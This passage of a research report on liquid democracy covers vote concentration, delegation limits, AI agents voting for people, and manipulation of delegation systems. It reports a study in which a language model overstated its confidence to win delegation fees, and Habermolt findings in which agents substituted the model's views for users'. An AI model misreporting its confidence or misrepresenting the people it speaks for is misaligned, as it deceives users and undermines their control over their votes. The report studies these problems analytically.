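votes, where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of steps from person *i* to the delegate. Suppose *p* is one half and 10,000 people form a single chain that ends with one delegate. The delegate could cast 10,001 votes but can expect to cast only about two. If the same 10,000 people delegated directly, the expected number would be 5,001. A later paper with the same main title as Zhang and Grossi's, *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026), gives the general limit for a chain of any length. It adds at most *q*/(1−*q*) expected votes, where *q* is the probability that a person leaves the vote to their delegate.

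Grossi and Nitsche conclude that passing votes along a chain limits power. They warn that restricting chains could backfire because people would delegate directly to the most prominent voter instead of to someone they know.

Their argument defends long chains well, but it is weaker as a defence of super-voters. The Pirate Party's network was moving towards direct delegations, which lose much less weight in this model. Even chains lose little weight when few people vote directly. If *p* is 0.1, three people in a chain add 2.4 expected votes out of three. The model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to vote directly, which Grossi and Nitsche acknowledge is unrealistic. People who delegate because they have no time may almost never vote themselves.

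The right to take back a vote is useful only to people who notice how their delegate votes. If an AI allocator picked different delegates for different issues, many voters might not know whom to watch.

### Why votes pile up

Visible popularity can attract more votes. Tally lets users sort delegates by voting power, by number of delegations or at random, and Messias and Ide argue that such rankings help powerful delegates gain more power. Their evidence is indirect and includes research on how product order affects sales on Amazon. Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, cite randomized experiments in which visible popularity attracted further endorsements online, but note that existing experiments on liquid democracy have not varied whether people can see others' delegations.

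Li and Pournaras model this herding by multiplying a delegate's appeal by (1+*c*)<sup>*h*</sup>, where *c* is the number of delegations received so far and *h* is the strength of herding. Suppose two delegates are equally appealing, but one already has nine delegations and the other has none. The first is about twice as likely to get the next vote if *h* is 0.3, ten times as likely if it is 1, and 32 times as likely if it is 1.5.

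In a simulation based on a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, raising *h* from 0 to 1.5 increased the top delegate's share of delegations from 14% to 64%. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.34 to 0.73 among delegates, but only from 0.44 to 0.48 across all voters, including those who voted directly.

Inactivity also concentrates voting power. Every person who neither votes nor delegates increases the share held by those who do, as Hall's figures show. A forgotten delegation also stays with the same delegate. Concentration may in turn drive people away. In the Pirate Party, many users became inactive while members were arguing about whether super-voters made the system undemocratic.

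Chains of delegation can concentrate votes further. Li and Pournaras simulated 150 voters who could see earlier delegations and pass on the votes they received. Under strong herding, nearly all the votes ended up with one delegate. When delegations were hidden, the largest share was about 24%, and the votes were spread about as widely as if ten delegates had held equal shares.

People's wish to keep power works against its concentration. In Zhang and Grossi's simulations, power was more equal in groups whose members cared more about having it, and when people had fewer contacts they could delegate their votes to.

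### Naming more than one delegate

Gölz and colleagues propose letting voters name several delegates and having an algorithm spread the votes among them. The method has a strong theoretical guarantee when people choose at random. In simulations of up to 5,000 people, naming two delegates instead of one greatly reduced the number of votes held by the most powerful delegate, even with herding, where a delegate's appeal grew in proportion to their popularity. Naming a third delegate added little, and the method still helped when only some people named two. The algorithm's choice is essential, because picking one of the two at random worked about as badly as letting people name only one.

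The method fails when herding is very strong. When appeal grew with the square of popularity, 99% of delegators named the same person twice, and nearly all the votes went to one delegate. Gölz and colleagues consider herding this strong unrealistic. But an AI adviser could create a similar problem by recommending the same two people to everyone. The algorithm could then at best split the delegated votes evenly between them.

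Gölz and colleagues could not test their algorithm on real delegations because the Pirate Party's privacy officer could not share its data. The algorithm ignores competence. If a voter names one excellent delegate and one good one, it may assign the vote to the good one because the excellent one is too popular.

### Hiding delegations until the count

Li and Pournaras try to prevent herding by keeping delegations secret while people are making them. Their system has four steps:

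1. Each voter submits an encrypted list of delegates in order of preference and can add a fallback ballot with their own vote.
2. A committee holds the keys in pieces. No small group of members can open the votes early.
3. After voting closes, the committee releases the keys. The software gives each vote to the first delegate on the voter's list who took part. If the delegations form a loop, it moves someone in the loop to their next choice.
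4. If none of a voter's delegates can cast the vote, the software counts the fallback ballot. Anyone can then check the whole count.

The secrecy is also meant to make it harder to buy votes before the count. The backups and the fallback ballot are meant to keep delegated votes from being lost when a popular delegate fails to vote.

Li and Pournaras simulated such failures using ballots from 20 participatory budgeting elections, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. They removed the 30% of delegates who held the most votes. This left 26.4% of all votes uncounted when each voter named only one delegate, but only 3.0% with backup delegates and fallback ballots. The next table shows how herding changed the losses in five of these elections.

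| Ballot design | No herding | Strong herding (*h* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One delegate | 26.2% | 48.9% |
| Ranked backups | 16.8% | 43.2% |
| Ranked backups and fallback ballot | About 3% | About 3% |

Backups help little under strong herding, because people's second and third choices tend to be popular delegates who have also failed. The 3% figure follows from the simulation's assumptions. Delegates make up a tenth of voters, and every delegator has a fallback ballot, so if 30% of delegates fail, only those delegates, 3% of all voters, cast no ballot.

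Several of the model's parameters have no basis in data on real delegations:

- **Herding strength.** Nobody has measured *h* in a delegation network. Li and Pournaras take a plausible range of 0 to 1.5 from other online networks and assume that secrecy reduces it to zero.
- **Willingness to delegate.** The model treats the less informed half of voters as people who would otherwise abstain, then lets them delegate. Li and Pournaras know of no study showing that such people would do so in a real election.
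- **Fallback ballots.** If only half of the delegators provided one, the loss across the 20 elections would be about 10%. The model also expects people who would otherwise have stayed away to fill in a ballot just in case.
- **Backups.** The number of delegates each person names depends on an assumed probability.

Li and Pournaras also assume values for how strongly voters prefer delegates of similar age, neighbourhood and politics, although changing these values had little effect on their results. They suggest estimating *h* from public records of DAO delegations.

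Counting more votes does not necessarily make the result more representative. In the Aarau simulation, Li and Pournaras tested how closely the ranking of projects matched the one produced when everyone voted. The two rankings agreed on 84.7% of pairs of projects when the less informed half of voters abstained, and on 82.5% when that half delegated their votes. A free clothes exchange and a boule project lost their funding when that half abstained. Delegation rarely restored it, because the delegates were mostly older people who gave these projects few points.

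The delegations also become public after each count. Everyone then knows who was popular, so herding could return at the next vote. Keeping delegations secret until the count doesn't stop an AI from recommending the same delegate to everyone.

### Caps, expiry dates and discounts

The theorems require very tight caps on delegates' votes, but a looser cap can still stop a single person from taking control. The main practical objection, which Gölz and colleagues take from LiquidFeedback's developers, is that people can evade a cap by copying a popular delegate's ballot. The delegate then keeps the same influence, but the official count no longer shows it.

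A softer method is to count the square root of a person's votes, so that 100 votes count as 10. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) shows that this improves the Gini coefficient of token holders' power and the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of holders who together have a majority. When votes are delegated, the hundredth vote adds only 0.05 to the delegate's total, so a voter who chooses a popular delegate loses almost all of their say. The method also rewards people who split their votes among several accounts.

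A discount reduces a vote's weight each time someone passes it on. This weakens delegates at the end of long chains. But Grossi and Nitsche's warning applies here too, because voters can avoid most of the discount by delegating directly to a super-voter.

Expiry dates remove forgotten delegations by cancelling any that voters don't renew, but they don't necessarily make power more equal. If every delegate loses half their delegations, each still has the same share of delegated power, and a DAO will find it harder to reach its quorum. Well-known delegates might even gain share if they are better at reminding supporters to renew.

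A small example shows how much these limits might reduce accuracy. Suppose a group of 21 contains a specialist, eight people with competence 0.6 who vote directly, and 12 people with competence 0.5 who delegate to the specialist. Six of the 12 delegate directly, and the other six delegate through one of the first six. Everyone believes the specialist has competence 0.9. The table gives the group's accuracy if that belief is correct and if the specialist's competence is only 0.6.

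| Limit | Specialist's share of votes | Accuracy if competence is 0.9 | Accuracy if it is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 21 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Cap of five, excess votes not counted | 5 of 13 | 90.3% | 63.7% |
| Cap of five, excess delegators vote themselves | 5 of 21 | 87.7% | 65.0% |
| Half of delegations expire | 7 of 15 | 90.1% | 60.6% |
| All delegations expire | 1 of 9 | 80.3% | 73.3% |
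| Each step halves a vote | 5.5 of 13.5 | 90.3% | 63.7% |
| Each step removes 70% of a vote | 3.3 of 11.3 | 88.7% | 69.6% |

Moderate limits barely reduce accuracy here, because the specialist's first few extra votes provide most of the benefit. These limits also give some protection if the specialist is worse than expected. Letting every delegation expire gives the most protection but lowers accuracy by nearly ten percentage points if the specialist is good. The two versions of the cap differ because the excess delegators are no more accurate than chance, so making them vote adds noise.

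The simplest version of the cap is also the hardest to defend to the people it affects, because it discards eight members' votes. In a decision about whose homes to protect first, those members may have chosen a delegate who shares their interests. Asking them to name another delegate or provide a fallback ballot would keep the cap without discarding their votes.

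## AI agents that vote on a person's behalf

When many people choose the same few delegates, those delegates accumulate votes. If each voter had a personal AI agent as a delegate, no delegate would hold more than one person's vote, and nobody would have to find an acquaintance who understood the issue and was willing to do the work. But if a million agents run on the same few models, they may make the same mistakes, and those models could have the concentrated influence that popular delegates used to have.

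### How a personal voting agent works

Vitalik Buterin has made the best-known proposal for DAOs. In a January 2026 post quoted in The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, he wrote that people who have to make decisions every week take part eagerly for a month and then lose the will to vote or even to stay informed. To solve this problem, he proposed "personal governance agents" in February, private language models that learn from a person's own writing. *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026) reports that these agents would automate voting on thousands of DAO decisions.

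An agent of this kind works in four steps:

1. It gathers evidence about its user, such as their writing, their past conversations and what they have told it directly.
2. When a proposal arrives, it estimates how the user would vote.
3. If the answer seems clear, it votes.
4. If it is unsure, it asks the user.

Buterin contrasted this with a future in which "AI becomes the government", which he called dystopian. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he also objected to ordinary delegation, because people lose their influence once they hand their votes to a small group.

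An agent can make far fewer errors if it asks the holder about the votes it is unsure of. Suppose a token holder faces 100 ballots a year, and the agent has a 95% chance of voting as the holder would on 70 of them but only a 60% chance on the other 30. If it votes on everything, it will get about 15 or 16 votes wrong. If it asks about the 30, it will get three or four wrong, and the holder will answer 30 questions instead of 100. This works only if the agent can identify which 30 to ask about. If it is wrongly confident about those too, it will never ask, and the holder will have little reason to check its votes.

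Someone also has to decide whether the agent should abstain or vote on its best guess when the user ignores its question. Among people who are tired of voting, that default could determine a large share of the ballots.

The agents would need very personal data. Rodrigues reports that Buterin's scheme would protect this data with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that someone is entitled to vote without revealing who they are, and with secure environments that process private data without exposing it. The same tools are meant to prevent bribery and coercion, but they cannot be used to check whether an agent has understood its user.

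César Hidalgo proposed something similar for states in 2018 under the name augmented democracy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) places it between representative and direct democracy. Voters in an election choose between bundles of policies, so someone who likes one candidate's tax plan and the other's school plan has to give up one of them. A "digital twin", a software agent that models one citizen's preferences, could support both. A more radical version would give every citizen an agent and let the agents vote on all legislation, with no elected representatives. As such an agent votes on more issues, its user is likely to look at a smaller share of its votes.

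### How accurately agents predict individual choices

Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo tested the idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had picked the policy they preferred from each of a series of random pairs, taken from 67 policies in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on some of these choices and had them predict the rest. They compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's.

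The models' predictions tended to be more accurate than the bundle rule's. This is a modest test because the rule uses only one fact about each person and cannot choose between two policies from the same candidate. The models also learned from answers to the same kind of question they were later tested on, an advantage that an agent reading someone's emails would lack. All six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, are far weaker than current ones. The study is best read as early evidence that people's policy preferences differ from their party's in ways that software can detect.

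In *Generative AI Voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B survey information about real voters, such as their age, politics and the kinds of project they favoured, and asked the models to fill in each voter's ballot. They then scored how many pairs of options the AI ballots ranked the same way as the real ones.

| Vote | Options | Average match with the voter's own ballot |
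|---|---|---|
| US elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 | 2 | 82.3% |
| Survey before a budget vote in Aarau | 5 projects | 27.2% |
| The budget vote itself | 33 projects | 5.2% |

The models' votes also changed with the type of ballot. People's choices on the same projects were 97% consistent across ballot types, compared with 72% for GPT-3.5, which suggests that the model's choices partly reflected the ballot's layout rather than the voter's preferences. The most useful information was what voters had said about types of project. When Majumdar and colleagues removed it, the match fell by 18%, compared with 3.5% when they removed political interest.

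These models date from 2020 to 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what an agent could do now. A choice between two parties will probably remain easier to predict than a ranking of 33 local projects. Voters most need help with budget votes and DAO proposals, which tend to be harder to predict.

*DAO-AI* reported a much higher match, 93% across 3,383 proposals, but it measured how often the agent's choice matched the final result, and the agent did not represent anyone in particular. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini and had instructions to choose whatever would maximize the organization's long-term growth. The average human voter matched the final result only 76.6% of the time. Copying the running count does not explain the agent's higher score, because the agent still matched 91.7% of results when it saw only what was available before voting began. It scored high mainly because most of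 the proposals were easy to predict. On the median proposal, 99% of voting power backed the winning option. On the 156 proposals where the winner had 60% or less, the agent matched the result 54% of the time.

Agreement with the result of a vote is also the wrong measure for a personal agent. An agent that always voted with the majority would score 100% and misrepresent every user who disagreed with the majority. A fair test would compare the agent's vote with its own user's, especially when that user is in the minority.

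### What happened when people used them

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which agents follow most of Buterin's steps. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a text file that serves as its memory. It checks the open discussions at intervals the user chooses and joins those where it thinks its memory is good enough to represent the user. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may draft a proposed group statement, and ranks all the statements other agents have drafted. The platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. If a new statement arrives later, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next check, so the count temporarily includes preferences that neither the users nor their agents have formed.

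By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the same in content. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is".

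Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the user's. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the people who did them may already have had more distinctive views. Two other results fit this suspicion. Users with longer memory files did not get more distinctive opinions, and agents that users ran themselves, which could use other models, were just as alike, with a similarity of 0.747.

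Users could correct all of this, but hardly any did. Of 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on Habermolt, eight had ever revised one, although the platform emailed users every week about an action by their agent that might have misrepresented them. A correction usually updated the agent's memory, and so its later opinions, but didn't change the opinions it had already given elsewhere. The busier the agent, the more of these its user would have to find and fix by hand. Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, expects AI to shift people's effort in governance towards managing the bots, but most Habermolt users seem to have skipped that work too.

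People may still be content with a decision when an agent speaks for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways for 746 Americans to help divide an AI safety budget. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. They generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. The other members of every group were AI agents playing invented people, so the study does not compare agents with an ordinary human meeting. Someone who sends an agent also misses some of the arguments that might have changed their mind. Participants' own views shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points of the budget when an agent spoke for them, slightly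 less than the 15.4 points when they took part themselves.

Having one agent each did not give people equal influence. In 5,947 budget discussions among agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions and the models. The final budget was closer to a person's preferences if their agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative, stated its preferences as numbers or spoke later in each round. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them accurately. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents running on the four other models, and agents running on Mistral Large had the least. Agents that only cast a ballot avoid these differences, but agents that argue before voting give more power to users who know how to instruct them or can pay for a better model.

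### Standing in for people who do not vote

Majumdar and colleagues also asked whether imperfect AI-generated ballots could improve a result when few people vote. They removed some of the real Aarau ballots, had GPT-3.5 fill in replacements, and measured how much closer the replacements brought the winning projects to those chosen by the full electorate.

Their answer depends on the voting rule. The usual method for budget votes, which they call utilitarian greedy, funds the most popular project, then the next, until the money runs out. The method of equal shares instead divides the budget equally among the voters and spends each person's share only on projects they supported. Suppose 100 voters have €100,000 to spend, and a sports hall and a library each cost €80,000. If the hall has 51 supporters and the library 49, greedy funds the hall, but two wrongly predicted ballots are enough to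 fund the library instead. Under equal shares, the hall's supporters have only €51,000 and the library's €49,000, so neither is funded and the money goes to smaller projects. A €20,000 playground with 40 supporters costs each of them €500. If wrong predictions remove ten of those supporters, the other 30 pay about €667 each and the playground is still funded, provided they have enough of their shares left.

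In Aarau, the winners chosen with AI ballots matched the real winners much better under equal shares and a similar proportional rule (68.8% on average) than under the greedy rule. This was partly because equal shares picks more winners, but when Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners, its match was still 21% higher. The stability comes from the rule itself, since equal shares kept 84% of its winners even when 80% of voters were missing and no AI ballots replaced theirs. A town that adopted equal shares would therefore be better protected against bad AI ballots and have less reason to use them.

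AI ballots helped most when they stood in for people who seemed most likely not to vote. In one test, 126 of the 252 voters had little engagement with politics. Under the equal shares voting rule, AI ballots for 94 of these 126 recovered up to 50% more of the lost accuracy than AI ballots for randomly chosen voters. The advantage was 40% for people with poor digital skills and 25% for those with little trust in institutions. When people in these groups didn't vote, projects that should have won lost, and AI ballots cast on their behalf tended to bring those projects back.

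Majumdar and colleagues chose these "abstainers" by their survey answers. All of them had voted, so the AI ballots could be checked against real ones. Real abstainers have usually not filled in a survey about their favourite projects, so an agent would know much less about them. They may also differ from voters with similar profiles in whatever kept them from voting. The experiment is good evidence that filling in missing ballots can help when the agent has recent, relevant answers from the person, but weak evidence about people who have given none.

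### Why a million agents may not be a million votes

In the jury theorem, large groups do well because individual errors cancel out. If the errors of any two voters have correlation ρ and each vote has variance σ², the variance of the average of *n* votes is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

The average of *m* independent votes has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

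$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With 1,000 votes and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the effective number of votes is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Adding voters barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

| Correlation | 1,000 votes | 1,000,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Suppose average competence is 0.6, but everyone's competence rises and falls together from one decision to the next, following a beta distribution that gives a correlation of 0.1 between votes. A group of 1,000 is then right about 74% of the time, compared with 73% for the flood committee of ten independent members with the same competence.

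Using several models helps only as far as the models differ. Suppose agents running on the same model have a correlation of 0.5. If everyone uses one model, the effective number of independent agents is about 2. If people divide equally among three models and the correlation between models is 0.1, that number rises to about 4.3. If the correlation between models is 0.4, it rises only to about 2.3.

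The formula applies to errors, but agents can also agree because their users do. If a million people want lower fees, their agents should all vote for lower fees. The concern in a vote about preferences is that agents may misread their users in the same direction. Suppose 52% of a large electorate favour the wall and every agent has a 90% chance of voting as its user would, with independent errors. The wall gets about 51.6% and wins. Now suppose 7% of the electorate are wall supporters whose agents vote for the pumps, and only 3% are pump supporters whose agents vote for the wall. The wall gets 48% and loses, although the agents are still right about 90% of users.

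In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro compares this with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters and concludes that the three models behave like one oracle with some noise.

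That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the outcome enters every model's error and so creates a correlation by itself. Two forecasters who picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1, without reading the questions, would have an error correlation of 0.75 if half the answers were "yes". So 0.77 does not belong in the formula as a measure of how often AI votes fail together. Measuring that requires comparing how often two models choose the wrong side of the same question with how often they would do so by chance.

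Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Switching providers doesn't remove a bias that different companies' models share. Together with the similar opinions on Habermolt, this shared bias is a good reason to expect voting agents' errors to be correlated, though neither study gives a value of ρ for them.

Spiro then tested whether people absorb the models' errors. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and compared the Metaculus community's forecasts before and after. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but only about as much as they would if people were moving towards the truth. Once he allowed for that, the models' remaining influence was small and not statistically significant. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated.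 It also used the first forecast after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old, so it doesn't measure the effect of using AI for years. In a rougher comparison across five subject areas, human errors resembled the models' errors less after ChatGPT than before. Spiro interprets this to mean that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data.

Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the models he tested and have little reason to copy them. Whether people adopt a model's errors matters less for voting agents, because an agent's error goes directly into the count even if it convinces no one.

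### Inferred votes and missing votes

Leaving abstainers out also has drawbacks. Suppose a town of 1,000 people is choosing between the sea wall and the pumps, and only 400 vote. If 55% of voters but only 40% of non-voters support the wall, it wins even though most of the town prefers the pumps. The table shows what would happen if agents voted for the 600 non-voters.

| Treatment of the 600 non-voters | Wall | Pumps |
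|---|---|---|
| All vote for themselves | 460 | 540 |
| Nobody counts them | 220 | 180 |
| Agents 80% accurate for everyone | 484 | 516 |
| Agents 60% accurate for everyone | 508 | 492 |
| Agents 80% accurate, all errors favour the wall | 580 | 420 |

If the agents are equally accurate for both sides, they need to be right roughly two thirds of the time to give the town the result it wants. That does not seem demanding for a choice between two options, but bias can do more harm than low accuracy. In the last row, the agents are correct for 80% of people, yet the wrong option wins with 58% of a full turnout instead of 55% of a poor one. Without the inferred votes, everyone can at least see that 600 people did not vote. In a DAO, the inferred votes could also satisfy a quorum, which is meant to stop a decision when too few people have paid attention.

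If non-voters want much the same as voters, leaving them out does little damage and agents can only add errors. The case for agents therefore depends on the two groups wanting different things. A town could measure the difference by asking 200 randomly chosen non-voters how they would have voted. The answers would be accurate to within about seven percentage points, 19 times out of 20. That is accurate enough to reveal the agents in the last row, which report 60% support for the wall among people who give it 40%. Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors tested a similar method, starting with a random sample of their Brazilian participants and using language models to predict further choices. The result was closer to the preferences of the whole group than the sample alone.

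When a decision has a correct answer, abstention may be useful because people who know little can leave the decision to others, as in Mooers and colleagues' experiments. An agent that voted as those people would have voted would put their guesses back into the count. If the agent relied on its own knowledge instead, its vote might be better informed, but the votes cast for thousands of non-voters would then be copies of one model's opinion.

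Some people stay away to boycott a vote or deny it a quorum. Majumdar and colleagues exclude them and say that AI representation may be unwanted in such cases. An agent cannot easily tell from someone's history whether they are boycotting or fatigued. The obvious safeguard is to represent only people who have signed up, which also partly answers whether a vote that nobody expressed can bind anyone. But people with poor digital skills or little trust in institutions are probably the least likely to sign up for an AI delegate, and they are among the people whose ballots contributed most to restoring the result in Aarau.

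## How weights and delegations can be manipulated

Asking people to sign up for an AI delegate works only if each sign-up belongs to a different person. An allocator that sets weights or routes delegations has the same requirement, and it also relies on other inputs that people can falsify, such as ratings, delegations and what voters tell their agents.

### Fake identities

Suppose an allocator gives each account a weight between 1 and 5, depending on its owner's estimated competence, and new accounts start at 1. Someone who opens six accounts can then outvote the best-rated member, six votes to five, without knowing anything about the subject being voted on. In general, the number of new accounts needed to outvote the best-rated member must exceed the largest weight divided by the smallest. Outvoting 100 members with an average weight of 3, even if they all vote together, takes 301 fake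 accounts.

Lowering the minimum weight to 0.1 raises these numbers to 51 and 3,001. But real newcomers start with the same weight as fake ones, so the lower minimum also takes away most of their influence.

Someone can also use fake accounts to manufacture a good record. Ten decisions between two options have 1,024 possible voting patterns, so a person with 1,024 accounts can cover every pattern, and one account will be right all ten times. The correction for luck used earlier would still put that account's competence at 0.72, because it doesn't adjust for the other 1,023 accounts. In Littlestone and Warmuth's algorithm, everyone starts with a weight of one, so a member who has lost most of their weight can regain it by opening a new account.

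The obvious defence is to check that each account belongs to a different person, as a town can do with its electoral register. But if the register also links names to accounts, whoever holds it can see how people voted, whom they trusted and how the allocator rated them. An employer or vote buyer with access could check whether someone had voted as told.

Cryptography can reduce this conflict. An official checks a person's documents once and issues a digital credential. For each ballot, the credential produces a tag that doesn't reveal the person's name but is the same if they vote twice, so the software can reject the second vote.

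Weights based on past accuracy make privacy harder to protect. To calculate them, the allocator has to link each person's votes across decisions, for example through a lasting pseudonym. In a committee of ten, a few years of votes under one pseudonym would probably reveal who cast them. Each person could instead keep their own record and prove only the resulting weight, but this requires a more complicated system. None of these designs stops people from lending or selling their credentials.

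Electoral registers have long limited double voting, but they don't also have to keep a private score for every voter. Li and Pournaras avoid the problem by starting from a fixed, published list of eligible accounts.

An outsider can also manipulate delegations by adding fake voters. *The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy* (Alouf-Heffetz, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard it is to make a chosen person the most powerful delegate by adding a limited number of voters. If each voter accepts at most one delegate, a fast method works. The outsider first adds voters who delegate to the chosen person or to that person's existing followers, then voters who delegate to those just added. If voters can accept several delegates, the problem is NP-hard, because the outsider's plan has to work whichever acceptable delegates the software picks.

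This hardness gives little protection against fake accounts. In the model, the outsider chooses from a pool of people who already have their own preferences about delegates. Someone who creates fake accounts also sets those accounts' preferences, and can have every account accept only the chosen person as a delegate.

### Ratings by peers

When an allocator has no known answers to check members against, it may base their weights on how they rate one another. Suppose honest ratings would give members A, B and C weights of 4, 3 and 3, so that any two can outvote the third. If A's harsh ratings bring B and C down to 1.5 each, A holds 4 of the 7 votes and decides alone, without having exaggerated their own ability.

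A selection rule is impartial if nothing members report about others can affect their own chance of being selected. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2011), in *Sum of Us*, study groups in which each member names the others they trust and the rule selects a fixed number of people, ideally those with the most support. They prove that an impartial rule that makes no use of chance cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the support that the best selection would have. The proof is short when the rule selects one person:

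1. Suppose A and B name each other and nobody else names anyone. A rule that guarantees some support must select A or B. Say it selects A.
2. If B had named nobody, B would be the only member with any support, so the rule would have to select B.
3. B therefore gains by withdrawing support for A, and the rule is not impartial.

Adding randomness solves this. The flood committee could split at random into two groups of five, count only the support each member receives from the other group, and select the member with the most support in each group. Alon and colleagues prove that such methods achieve on average at least a quarter of the best possible support, and nearly all of it when they select many people.

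The drawback is that the rule ignores what members of the same group report about each other, and any two committee members have a four in nine chance of being grouped together. If the two best members land in the same group, only one of them can be selected.

*Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) finds a similar drawback when each member nominates exactly one other person and the rule involves no chance. Under any such impartial rule, either someone whom everybody else nominated can lose or someone whom nobody nominated can win.

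Both papers assume that people care only about being selected. Voters also care about the decision, so a supporter of the wall could name other supporters in the opposite group. Two people in opposite groups could agree to name each other, and someone with an account in both groups could name themselves. Impartial selection provably removes one motive for lying, but it needs an identity check and does not stop factions. Both papers are theoretical and do not test the rules on people competing for voting weight.

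### Overstated confidence

Allocators may also ask candidates how sure they are. *The Confidence Game* (2026) tests this in a repeated game in which an AI agent states its confidence, a user decides whether to delegate a task to it, and the agent earns a fee if the user does. Where theory predicts that an agent will always claim high confidence, a language model did so in about 72% of the cases in which its confidence was actually low. It misreported in every situation tested, even when future fees, and therefore a good reputation, mattered more.

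A scoring rule long used in forecasting tournaments could discourage agents from exaggerating their confidence. A forecaster who states a probability *r* of being right receives a penalty of (*r* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the forecaster was right and 0 if not. On average, the penalty is smallest when the forecaster states *r* honestly. But an agent that is 60% sure and claims 90% adds only 0.09 to its expected penalty, so it still gains by exaggerating if the extra delegations it wins are worth more to it than that. The penalty also can't be applied unless the correct answer becomes known.

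### Redirected delegations

An attacker can also redirect existing delegations through persuasion, payment or a stolen password. Suppose the wall leads the pumps by 60 votes to 40. The treasurer holds ten other people's votes and passes all 11 to someone who votes for the wall. If an attacker redirects the treasurer's delegation to a supporter of the pumps, the pumps win 51–49. If the same 11 people had each delegated directly to the wall supporter, the attacker would have had to redirect all 11 delegations. Long chains may limit the power of the delegate at the end, as Grossi and Nitsche argue, but they also create intermediate links that are worth attacking.

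Alouf-Heffetz, Inamdar and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy*, give each delegation a price and ask whether an outsider with a fixed budget can make a chosen option win. The answer depends on what voters can express:

| | Each ballot approves one option | Ballots can approve several options |
|---|---|---|
| One delegate per voter | Fast algorithm | NP-complete |
| Several delegates per voter | NP-complete | NP-complete |

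For each direct voter's followers, the fast algorithm calculates the lowest price of moving one vote, two votes and so on. It then combines these prices to find the cheapest way to put the chosen option ahead of every rival. When a voter has several delegates, the software merges their ballots into one. Even with one delegate per voter, the problem is hard when ballots can approve three options. It is not known whether it is also hard with two.

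The vote on the flood defences is the easy case. In the hard cases, the result concerns the worst possible networks, and an attacker needs only an affordable plan, not the cheapest one. Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues also give a method for voters with a single delegate that finds a plan as close to the lowest cost as desired. It requires that at least one ballot approves the chosen option and that no ballot approves both that option and a rival. Its running time grows steeply with the number of direct voters but much more slowly with the number of delegators, so an attack is easier to plan when a few delegates hold most of the votes.

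Before announcing a result, organizers could use the fast algorithm themselves to find the smallest set of changed delegations that could have produced it, then ask the affected voters to confirm their choices. This follows from the mathematics, but Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues did not test it as a defence.

### The market for votes on Arbitrum

On Arbitrum, a service called LobbyFi pays token holders to delegate to it, then sells the combined voting power for individual proposals. Attackers therefore don't need to redirect delegations one at a time.

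In spring 2025, LobbyFi offered to sell its votes in an election to the DAO's oversight and transparency committee. In a forum post titled *OpCo*, LobbyFi priced all of its voting power at 5 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain). If nobody paid that, the votes would go to the highest bidder in an auction, where the winning bid could be as low as 0.5 ETH. LobbyFi valued a seat at about 66 ETH in pay and bonuses, 13 times the full price. It considered the sale safe because the Arbitrum Foundation had already approved the candidates.

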